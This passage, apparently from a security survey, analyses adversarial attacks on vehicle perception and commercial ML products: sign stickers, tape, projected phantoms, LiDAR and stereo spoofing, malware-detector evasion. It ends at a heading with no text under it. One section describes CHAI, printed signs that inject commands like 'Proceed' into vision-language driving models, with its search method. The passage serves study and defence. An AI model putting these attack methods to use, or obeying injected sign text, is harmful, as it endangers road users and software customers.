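Most of the patterns in the dispute came from researchers who could inspect the model they were attacking. Someone who attacks a car on sale usually has to rely on a transfer attack, which means designing the pattern on one model and using it against another. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much weaker this can make an attack. They took an older fake-sign attack, which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none, and pasted its pattern into 1,000 simulated scenes. YOLO v3, the model used to design the pattern, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of them. Faster R-CNN did so in 20.4%, YOLO v4 in 0.9% and YOLO v5 in 0.5%.

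The older attack had tuned individual pixels to one network. Ma and colleagues instead used a text-to-image model to produce patterns that look like logos or street art. With YOLO v5 as the surrogate, their patterns succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average across eight detectors, and the lowest result was 42.0%. How far an attack's success rate drops on other models therefore depends heavily on the method, so an analyst can't estimate it by taking a standard amount off the white-box figure.

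### Four cars on a rooftop

Before 2024, researchers had tried a few of these attacks on single cars, one of them an unnamed model. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first larger test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars that recognise traffic signs and show them to the driver. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers. Of the four cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign type.

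They tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to keep the system from noticing a real sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB (Zhao and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign give 30 combinations.

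For each combination, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the empty roof of a parking structure. The attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needs to see a stop sign displayed before passing it, but a speed limit only at the moment of passing, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

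All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. With the stickers, the results were:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition, one with RP₂ computed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB computed on YOLO v5.

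The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The original papers generally counted video frames in which an academic model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. The published figures also did not help rank the attacks. FTE had the best transfer rate and a reported success on a commercial car, yet it failed on all four cars here. RP₂ had the worst rate, but in one combination it fooled C2 every time.

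The 6.67% figure averages over patterns that an attacker would discard after one failed test, so it is not the chance that an attacker will succeed against a particular car. Two of the six patterns worked every time against C2's stop-sign recognition, and an attacker needs only one. The team tested all 14 signs (12 altered and 2 unaltered) in a little over two hours per car, and anyone who can rent the same car model could do the same. Since ISO/SAE 21434 suggests rating the most feasible attack path, C2's manufacturer should start from the patterns that always worked. The other three manufacturers have only failed tests to work from, six for each car.

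### How far the rooftop results reach

Three runs per combination is a small sample, and a combination with a true success rate of 60% would still fail all three about 6% of the time. But if many combinations had middling rates, some should have produced both successes and failures. At a true rate of 50%, that would happen three times out of four. It happened in none of the 30 combinations, so most of the true rates are probably close to 0% or 100% under these conditions.

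The test conditions matter more. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gives the camera far more chances to detect the sign, so the test may understate how well hiding attacks work at normal speed. But Wang and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons, which helped the attacker because a camera can see the printed pattern clearly in that light. Ma and colleagues later found that their fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

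Wang and colleagues also had to reproduce the attacks, because none of the original teams had released their code. They consulted those teams and checked each copy against its original in the published set-up. The copies reached 60.5% for RP₂ (originally 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (originally 98.8%), so the failures are unlikely to be due to bad copies.

Their estimate of how widely the results apply is too high. They say the results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. To get this number, they counted every car sold by the five listed brands, although they had tested only one model from each of four of them.

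### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of the cars kept displaying a sign after the camera could no longer see it. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. C1 never behaved as if the sign were still there, but C2, C3 and C4 did in every run. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three displayed the speed limit as they passed it.

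They call this design spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that location. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

A car that memorises signs needs only one second of detection, however many frames its model misses before or after. Both sides of the 2017 dispute had instead assumed that a car would act on what its model read in most frames. Lu and colleagues expected a car to make the right decision most of the time because its model read most frames correctly. Eykholt and colleagues argued the opposite in 2018. They wrote that a real system would generally decide by a majority of predictions, and their stickers fooled the detector in a majority of frames.

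Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate, but it can't be the only one. All six attacks failed on C1, which doesn't memorise signs, while two hid the stop sign from C2, which does. The team could only speculate about what else about the models matters, because the manufacturers keep them secret.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

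Suppose a car's approach to a sign consists of $m$ moments, each just long enough for the system to detect and store a sign. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the attack fools the model at moment $j$, and assume for now that the outcomes at different moments are independent.

A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. The probabilities therefore multiply:

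$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

A fake sign needs to fool the model only once, after which the car remembers the fake. It fails only if the model resists at every moment, which has probability $\prod_j (1-p_j)$, so

$$P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-p_j)$$

With the same probabilities $p_j$, the fake sign is at least as likely to succeed, because an attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at one of them.

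The number of moments depends on the car's speed. If the system can detect the sign from distance $d$, the car drives at speed $v$ and storing a sign takes time $t$, then $m = d/(vt)$. Researchers don't usually measure success moment by moment. They divide the approach into $n$ stretches, often of five metres, and report the share of frames fooled in each, which Wang and colleagues write as $f_i$. They let each stretch stand in for the $m/n$ moments it contains:

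$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA estimates the system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA that of an "appearing" attack, their name for a fake sign.

Their simplest case has two stretches of road. The attack never fools the model in one and always fools it in the other, so the usual model-level average is 50%. If the calculation uses one moment from each stretch, an attack that hides a sign succeeds with probability $0 \times 1 = 0$, because the car detects and stores the sign in the stretch where the attack fails. A fake sign succeeds with probability $1 - (1-0)(1-1) = 1$, because the car needs to detect it only once. The same published average of 50% can therefore describe an attack that never works on the car or one that always does.

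The effect is also large when an attack performs equally well all the way. The following table is an illustration with ten independent moments, not a measurement:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack succeeds | Fake sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on the model fools the vehicle only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A fake sign that works only 10% of the time on the model fools the vehicle 65% of the time. Laboratory figures can therefore greatly overstate how well hiding attacks work and understate how well fake signs do.

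The independence assumption makes hiding look harder than it probably is. Consecutive video frames look nearly the same, so a model that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the ten moments always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%.

The formula also shows how much the 5 mph limit might have mattered. If a car needed one second to store a sign, the cars on the roof had about 22 chances to do so, and a car at 30 mph would have about four. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time at each chance, the sign would stay hidden through all of them about 10% of the time on the roof and 66% of the time on the road.

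### The older attacks under the new measure

Wang and colleagues printed patterns from the older attacks, filmed them outdoors from 30 metres away to zero, and calculated both measures. They averaged the system-level estimates over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storing times from 0.05 to 1 second, since they don't know the true storing time. The transfer columns are averages over six target models:

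| Hiding attack | White-box, frames fooled | White-box, system-level estimate | Transfer, frames fooled | Transfer, system-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Oddly, RP₂ and FTE score lower when the attacker knows the model than when they don't. The estimate is a product of probabilities, so a low success rate over one range of distances can reduce it sharply. The white-box RP₂ stickers fooled the detector in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the low rate at close range is enough to bring the estimate down.

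Zhao and colleagues had published both a hiding attack and a fake sign, and the new measure reverses their ranking. In the white-box test, the hiding attack fooled about three times as many frames as the fake sign, but its system-level estimate is 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the fake sign. A researcher who counted only frames would have warned car makers about the less effective attack. Counting frames can also make an improvement look more useful than it is. Zhao and colleagues proposed a design to make fake signs work over longer distances. In this test, it raised the frame-level rate by 22 percentage points but the system-level estimate by less than 2, because that estimate was already 98.2%.

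A defence against a hiding attack works if the vehicle detects the real sign just once, but a defence against a fake sign has to prevent detection every time. Attacks that make the model mistake one sign for another are harder to classify, because the outcome depends on whether a later detection overwrites the stored one, which nobody has tested yet.

These system-level figures are estimates from a formula, and the cars' behavior didn't match it well. Wang and colleagues note that the average transfer estimate of about 13% resembles the low rate they saw on the roof. But if each run had an independent 13% chance of success, only about one combination in 500 would succeed in all three runs. On the roof, two of the 30 did. Success seems to have depended on the particular pattern and car, not on luck in each run. The formula helps explain why frame counts mislead, but an engineer who wants to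 know about a particular car should test that car with the printed sign.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

The rooftop test showed only whether a stop sign appeared on the car's dashboard display. An attentive driver can still see a sign that the display misses, so hiding the sign from the car causes harm only if the driver relies on the display or the car itself acts on signs. On a real road, a car might also get the sign's location from a map. The rooftop signs were temporary, so no map could have contained them, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested use maps in this way.

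Where the car does act on what it detects, the distance at which it first detects the sign is critical, but the formula for hiding attacks counts a detection at 3 metres the same as one at 30. In the white-box test, the SIB stickers hid the stop sign in over 99% of frames at every distance beyond 15 metres and did worse closer in. The estimate is only 45.1% because the formula counts a late detection as a failed attack. But a car at 30 mph covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 13 metres to stop, even braking hard at 7 m/s². If only detections beyond 15 metres counted, the same formula would put the attack's success above 90%. Eykholt and colleagues made this point in their 2017 note, and it considerably weakens the conclusion that the old hiding attacks don't work at the system level.

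One detection may be enough to put a fake sign on the dashboard, as the formula assumes, but the car also needs time to act on it. Ma and colleagues placed several fake signs in a driving simulator and counted how often the car stopped in ten runs per attack, with random starting positions. The car stopped every time for their own pattern and never for the older ones, including the fake sign from Zhao and colleagues. They attribute this mainly to range, because the simulated car recognised the older signs only when it was too close for the detection to affect its decision. They also report 97% success for their pattern on two commercial sign-recognition systems, though in those tests they watched only the display.

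Whether a model's error changes how the vehicle drives can depend on the rest of the driving software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier studies with opposite results. Wang and others found that attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of objects could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. Sato and others found that patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-centring system steer the vehicle out of its lane before a driver would have time to react. The paper uses this contrast to argue for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle's response to an attack changes what its camera records next.

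Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns camera images into a path for the car, so they have no separate sign detector to fool. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several of these planners on recorded drives, using both digital changes to the images and printable patches. One planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its performance to the patches but a great deal to the digital changes. The paper attributes the small loss to the limits on what a single patch can do, not to any general robustness. If attackers can't access the camera's data, the patch result is still the relevant one for a car maker, though a better patch could change it.

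*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested how its attacks affected the behaviour of a simulated car. It corrupted the text input of driving models that take both text and images and reason in words before choosing a path. The attacked models often left their normal course, and some of these deviations led to collisions, driving off the road or driving in the wrong lane. The amount of harm depended on the model and the type of incident, and could not be predicted from the size of the error in the planned path alone. In a few runs, the attack happened to prevent an incident that would have occurred without it.

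## Attacks demonstrated on vehicles

Some researchers have attacked commercially sold cars and recorded what the cars did. These demonstrations are the strongest evidence against the critics, because a car that brakes or changes lane shows that the attack worked at every step from the printed object to the wheels. The three best-known cases date from 2019 and 2020, and each made a Tesla brake, speed up or steer the wrong way. Later work covers laser sensors, stereo cameras and driving models that read text, but much of it used recorded images, simulators or small robots.

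### Stickers on the road

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. The team had already used a software vulnerability to take full control of the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed images to its neural networks and read the outputs. They used this access to develop the attacks, but carrying them out on another car doesn't require it.

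The team began with the automatic wipers, which Tesla controls with a neural network instead of a rain sensor. The network takes the fisheye camera's image and outputs a rain score between 0 and 1, and the wipers start when the score is high enough. The team couldn't read the network's compiled layers, so they treated it as a black box. They tried published black-box methods that estimate gradients from many queries or train a surrogate model, but these were too slow because each query required a round trip to the car that took at least a second.

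Particle swarm optimisation worked better. It starts with a set of random noise patterns, 50 in this case, and moves each one towards the best version it has reached so far and the best that any of them has reached. In its standard form, pattern $x_i$ moves by a step $v_i$:

$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1\,(b_i - x_i) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the pattern's own best version, $g$ is the best in the whole swarm, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers, and $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The method needs only the rain score, not its derivatives. It raised the score of one image from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a change that people could hardly see. The team couldn't reproduce this noise outside the computer, so they put a television in front of the car and ran a search through the car's camera. A cell-like texture on the screen started the wipers.

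The lane attack matters more for safety. The team found it easier to fake a lane than to hide one, as with traffic signs. Weak digital noise barely affected the network's detection of a real lane line, and the physical patches that did hide the line were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. But when they added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a nonexistent lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the car, with Autosteer on, followed them into the oncoming lane.

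The team does not report how many times it tested the stickers or how often they worked, so the result shows only that the attack can work.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that a television directly in front of the windshield is "not a real-world situation", which is fair. It dismissed the lane attack because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. This controllability could lower the severity of the attack, but it doesn't make stickers harder to put on a road. Tesla had fixed the vulnerability that gave the team control of the computer, but it mentioned no change to lane recognition. The team tested only one software version, so their results don't show whether later versions have the same fault.

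### Two inches of tape

A year later, the security company McAfee used a piece of tape to make a Tesla speed up. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes its tests on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, which read speed limits with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye, built around Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

The researchers first attacked their own sign classifier, connected to a webcam. They found sets of stickers that made it read a 35 mph sign as 45, and the same attack also worked on three well-known image classifiers. When they tried adversarial stickers on the Teslas, the camera read 35 as 85 almost at once. They then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked with a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

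The error affected the car's speed only if the driver turned on cruise control by double-tapping the lever, which set the speed to the detected limit. This seemed to work only with the first version of the feature. The car then accelerated towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

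McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, and neither planned to fix the existing system. Mobileye said in a statement printed by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the altered sign could fool human drivers too. It might, but most drivers would realise that 85 is an implausible limit on a road where people drive at 35. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions handled such signs. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and couldn't fool it, though it calls this test very limited. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*.

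This case shows how much publishing an attack can change its rating. McAfee describes 18 months of research, which scores 19 points for time on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale. Needing an expert adds 6, and the total of 25 means very low feasibility. Someone who has read the article needs a roll of tape and a few minutes, which scores close to 0 and means high feasibility. Breier and Hou had asked for this distinction between a first attack and a repeat.

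### Projected pedestrians and half-second stop signs

Attackers can also use light instead of stickers. *Phantom of the ADAS*, which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2020, describes attacks that use "phantoms", flat images that a driver-assistance system treats as real objects. The researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. Projected lane lines made the car steer into the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The researchers also triggered false notifications from the Mobileye 630 PRO, another driver-assistance system. The attacker needs no access to the model and no special expertise, and the equipment costs a few hundred dollars.

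Having several kinds of sensor didn't protect the Model X, although people often argue that it would. The car braked for a projection even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which don't detect projections. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car brakes even if only the camera detects something. Extra sensors therefore protect a car only if its software can use them to overrule the camera.

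In a separate test, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign hidden in it for 500 milliseconds on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and the Tesla stopped. The team's website gives 125 milliseconds for a similar test with a Tesla, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising a *Wired* article, gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. The 125-millisecond figure is probably for the Mobileye.

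The stop-sign result is weaker evidence than the braking for a pedestrian. Tesla declined to comment on the team's early work because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign function. According to Threatpost, they replied that the change did not affect the braking or steering, and they left the stop-sign test out of that paper. They used a stop sign again in the 2021 demonstration but did not explain whether the function was standard by then. The researchers say Mobileye saw no flaw, since its system had detected an image of a street sign and that was "good enough".

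This is the only one of the three cases in which researchers found the fault again on newer hardware. An earlier version of the paper covered a Model X with hardware 2.5, and the conference version added hardware 3. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* suggests why such a fault might last. Unlike gradient-based noise, a phantom exploits "the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities", since a detector is supposed to find pedestrians and a projected pedestrian looks like one.

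The same fault can appear without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that hides a speed-limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car. It also mentions a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Car makers therefore have a reason to fix some of these faults even if they expect no attacks.

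### Lasers, mirrors and damaged lenses

Many self-driving vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and isn't affected by a projected picture. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains how it works. The sensor fires pulses at many fixed angles and times how long each reflection takes to return. A delay of $\Delta t$ corresponds to a distance of

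$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The sensor accepts any matching pulse, so an attacker who sends back a pulse of their own can create a point where there is no object. One metre corresponds to about 6.7 nanoseconds, which gives an idea of the timing this takes. Petit and others first did it by relaying pulses from another location, and Shin and others learned to control where the false points appeared.

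A sensor on a moving car is much harder to hit with a laser than one on a laboratory bench. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues addressed this problem in a paper on LiDAR spoofing at high speed and long distance, presented at the NDSS conference in 2025. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites a journal article on the same problem that covers both how to carry out the attack and how to detect it. An attacker who has to keep a laser on a moving sensor needs equipment that would score 4 points if specialised or 7 if bespoke, compared with 0 for tape.

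False or missing points lead to a crash only through further steps, which *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes. An attack that makes an object disappear from the LiDAR data causes a collision if the vehicle relies mainly on LiDAR when it combines data from its sensors, and if the attacker keeps the effect up almost continuously at close range. Other attacks target localisation, the software that works out the vehicle's position by matching LiDAR scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first practical attack of this kind. According to the review, such attacks typically make the vehicle drift off course.

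Mirrors are a cheaper way to mislead LiDAR. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors produce a phantom obstacle, and six of them make the vehicle mark an area about the size of a real car as occupied. The crash reported in the paper happened in CARLA, a driving simulator, when the attacked car made an emergency stop and the car behind it braked too late.

Some attacks alter the sensor itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches on a camera lens, and a paper at VehicleSec 2026 describes a perspective-shift attack that uses tape on the sensor. The materials are as simple as McAfee's, but the attacker has to touch the victim's car, not just a sign beside the road. The attacker can therefore choose a victim more easily but will have a harder time finding an opportunity.

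### Stripes and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras measure distance without lasers. Two cameras a distance $B$ apart record the same point at slightly different positions, and the software calculates the distance $Z$ from the difference $d$ between them, measured in pixels:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. To find $d$, the software looks for the place in the right-hand picture that best matches a given place in the left-hand one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then $d+s$ and $d-s$ match about as well as $d$.

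The size of the error follows from the geometry. Stripes that repeat every $P$ metres on a surface facing the cameras appear $s = fP/Z$ pixels apart. If the software is off by $n$ stripes, it calculates

$$Z' = \frac{fB}{d+ns} = Z\cdot\frac{B}{B+nP}$$

With cameras 0.3 metres apart and stripes every 0.1 metres, an error of one stripe puts the surface at 0.75 or 1.5 times its true distance. These ratios stay the same as the car gets closer.

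The University of Florida's September announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), describes an attack by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of that surface too close, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. They also developed defences and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test facility. The announcement names no car model and gives no success rate. The paper is due at the CCS conference in November.

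A few stripes won't always be enough to exploit this weakness. In *DepthVanish*, the software estimated the distance to a patch with a plainly repeated pattern as 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away, probably because the edges of the patch still gave the software something unique to match. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the gaps in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) builds its patches from sharp, repeated blocks with many holes instead of optimising every pixel. It tests them with a ground robot that has cameras mounted as high as an SUV's and drives to within 2 metres of the patch. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) relies more on optimisation. It uses a camouflage texture for a whole object and reports missed obstacles in simulations and real stereo captures. None of these three papers reports a test on a production car.

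Rampazzi points out that a fence can cause the same error as an attacker's stripes, so safety engineers would have to deal with the weakness even if no one exploited it.

### Signs that give orders to a driving model

The most widely reported recent attack, described in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), targets vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some experimental driving systems use such a model to choose the next action. The attacker puts up a sign with an order such as "Proceed", and the model may follow it.

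The attacker wants one sign that works in many situations. Let $\pi$ be the wording and colours of the sign, $g(I_i,\pi)$ the image $I_i$ with the sign in it, $p$ the system's own prompt and $y_i^t$ the answer the attacker wants. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f\big(p,\, g(I_i,\pi)\big) = y_i^t\,\big]$$

which is the number of images on which the model $f$ gives that answer. A second language model suggests short phrases and improves them based on which ones worked. The attack then tries random combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful ones, and draws the next batch from similar combinations. All of this takes only queries to the model, though the attacker also has to know the prompt. Burbano and colleagues tried white-box optimisation as well and found no significant gain.

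The 81.8% success rate in the headlines comes from DriveLM, a research driving system, running on GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues inserted the signs digitally into images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, so the test did not involve a moving vehicle. On new images, the same signs raised the share of answers the attacker wanted from 2.1% to 81.9%. Another model, InternVL, gave the dangerous answer the attacker wanted 33.1% of the time without any attack, and the signs raised that share only to 51.3%.

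They also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with a second robot in its way. With GPT-4o, the share of "proceed" commands rose from 4.3% to 87.8% with the sign on the second robot and to 92.5% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, the share rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These are percentages of the model's commands on photographs taken in different positions and lighting, not collision rates, so even the robot test is closer to a model-level result than it sounds.

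The title of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* therefore overstates the result. In Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), Mobileye replies that the attack would matter only if a car relied on such a model alone for sensing and control, and that its own cars combine several models with safety rules. An unnamed source at a self-driving company adds that no production car is yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. Both have a commercial interest, but nothing in Burbano and colleagues' tests contradicts them. The study is a warning to anyone designing a car controlled solely by such a model, but it provides little evidence about the cars now on the road.

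### Gradients, hand work and trial and error

| Attack | Tested on | How the researchers found it | What an attacker needs | Measured effect | Response and later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper image (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Production car: Tesla Model S | Gradient-free search on the car | Screen near the car | Wipers started | Tesla: not a real-world situation; no later test reported |
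| Road stickers (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Production car: Tesla Model S | By hand, with access to the network's output | Small stickers | Car entered the oncoming lane; no success rate | Tesla: driver can override; no later test reported |
| Tape on a sign (McAfee) | Production cars: 2016 Tesla Model S and X | Stickers from a surrogate model, then trial and error | Two inches of tape | Camera read 35 as 85; car accelerated | No fix planned for the old camera; newer one resisted a limited test |
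| Phantoms (Nassi and colleagues) | Production car: Tesla Model X; also Mobileye 630 PRO | Trial and error | Projector or screen | Tesla braked and changed lane | Mobileye saw no flaw; fault present on Tesla hardware 2.5 and 3 |
| Mirrors (*Seeing is Deceiving*) | Crash shown in a simulator | Geometry of reflections | Mirrors | Emergency stop and rear-end crash | None reported |
| Stripes (University of Florida) | Simulation and an unnamed vehicle at a test site | Geometry of stereo matching | Projected pattern | Part of a vehicle appeared too close; no success rate | None reported |
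| Text sign (Burbano and colleagues) | Dataset images and a small robot | Gradient-free search by queries | Printed sign | 81.8% on images, 87.8–92.5% on robot photographs (GPT-4o) | Mobileye: no issue for its design |

None of the attacks on production Teslas needed gradients in its final form. McAfee's came closest, because its researchers started with stickers computed for their own classifier, but the tape worked without them. The Tencent team had the best access of any team here and still found gradient estimation too slow. When the team used optimisation to try to hide a lane line, it got only conspicuous patches, but it was able to create a false lane by placing three squares by hand.

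The demonstrations support the critics' view of how attackers would work, and contradict the idea that attacks on the models in real cars are confined to the laboratory. An analyst who dismisses a threat because it requires gradients may overlook a version that can be carried out with tape. Optimisation still helps in some cases. In Burbano and colleagues' tests, well-chosen phrases in plain colours made DriveLM proceed 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and optimised colours raised this to 84%.

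The table also makes the attacks look more effective than they are, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works on a car than one that fails. When Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four cars and reported every result, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

### What one model year shows about another

Whether an attack on one version of a car also works on others depends on what caused the fault. The tape exploited how one camera system read one digit, so a supplier could remove the fault with a new model, and McAfee's short test suggests that Mobileye did. Phantoms work because the car is designed to act on the camera's detections even when other sensors disagree. A better detector wouldn't change that design, and the fault appeared on two generations of Tesla hardware. The stripes exploit the geometry of stereo matching, which cameras from different makers share,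 so the University of Florida team's finding is the most likely of the three to apply to other products.

Because of software updates, a car's model year is a poor guide to whether an attack will work on it. Two Teslas of the same year can run different versions of Autopilot, and an old car can receive a new version, so an analyst needs to know which hardware and software versions the researchers tested. The sticker test on version 2018.6.1 is weak evidence about a Tesla in 2026 until someone repeats it on one.

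A fix in a new product also doesn't protect cars already sold. McAfee expected the old Mobileye cameras to remain common for some time after the new ones arrived, and neither company planned to update the old ones. A manufacturer would have to rate the two versions separately, and the attack would stay highly feasible on the old one as long as those cars are on the road.

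## Attacks demonstrated on commercial APIs and production detectors

Many machine-learning products are software that customers install on their own computers or use through an API, an interface that takes inputs over the internet and returns the model's outputs. These products are easier to experiment on than cars. After a failed attempt, an attacker can try again within seconds, without printing a new sticker and driving past the sign again, and can keep trying for months. An attack that works may then affect every customer of the product, whereas a sticker affects only the cars that pass one sign.

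Being able to retry easily matters because attacks often fail at first. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes lessons from attacking deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to the software. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. But an attack that works one time in twenty has a $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop responding after several wrong inputs. They report no success rates, so it's hard to say how much this would help.

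API providers can also record attempted attacks and replace the model for all customers at once, whereas the Mobileye cameras that McAfee fooled stayed on the road unchanged.

### Malware detectors and borrowed content

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes an early attack on a commercial detector. Without using gradients, the security company Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a machine-learning model to score files. The researchers installed the product, studied how it calculated its scores, and found that it strongly favoured text from a particular video game. When they added such text to malicious files, the product accepted all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384 samples.

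Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, said this was not a universal bypass because it affected only one of the product's protections. The company still removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. Because of the other protections, the 90% figure doesn't show how often malware would get past the whole product on a customer's computer. But anyone who knew the method could apply it to new malware with almost no work, since the added text doesn't change what a program does.

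Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, used a similar idea against commercial antivirus products they had no copy of. They inserted pieces of harmless programs into Petya, a well-known ransomware program. To choose the pieces, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best attempts, and tested each attempt on a detector on their own computer. They then uploaded the altered file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The number of products that detected Petya fell from 59 to 40.

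This is a single example of a transfer attack without gradients, but Demetrio and colleagues say the same attack worked on many other malware programs in earlier research. The Petya test had no control file with randomly chosen additions, so some of the 19 products might have missed any altered version, especially products that recognise known files by their exact content.

### Gmail's file-type model

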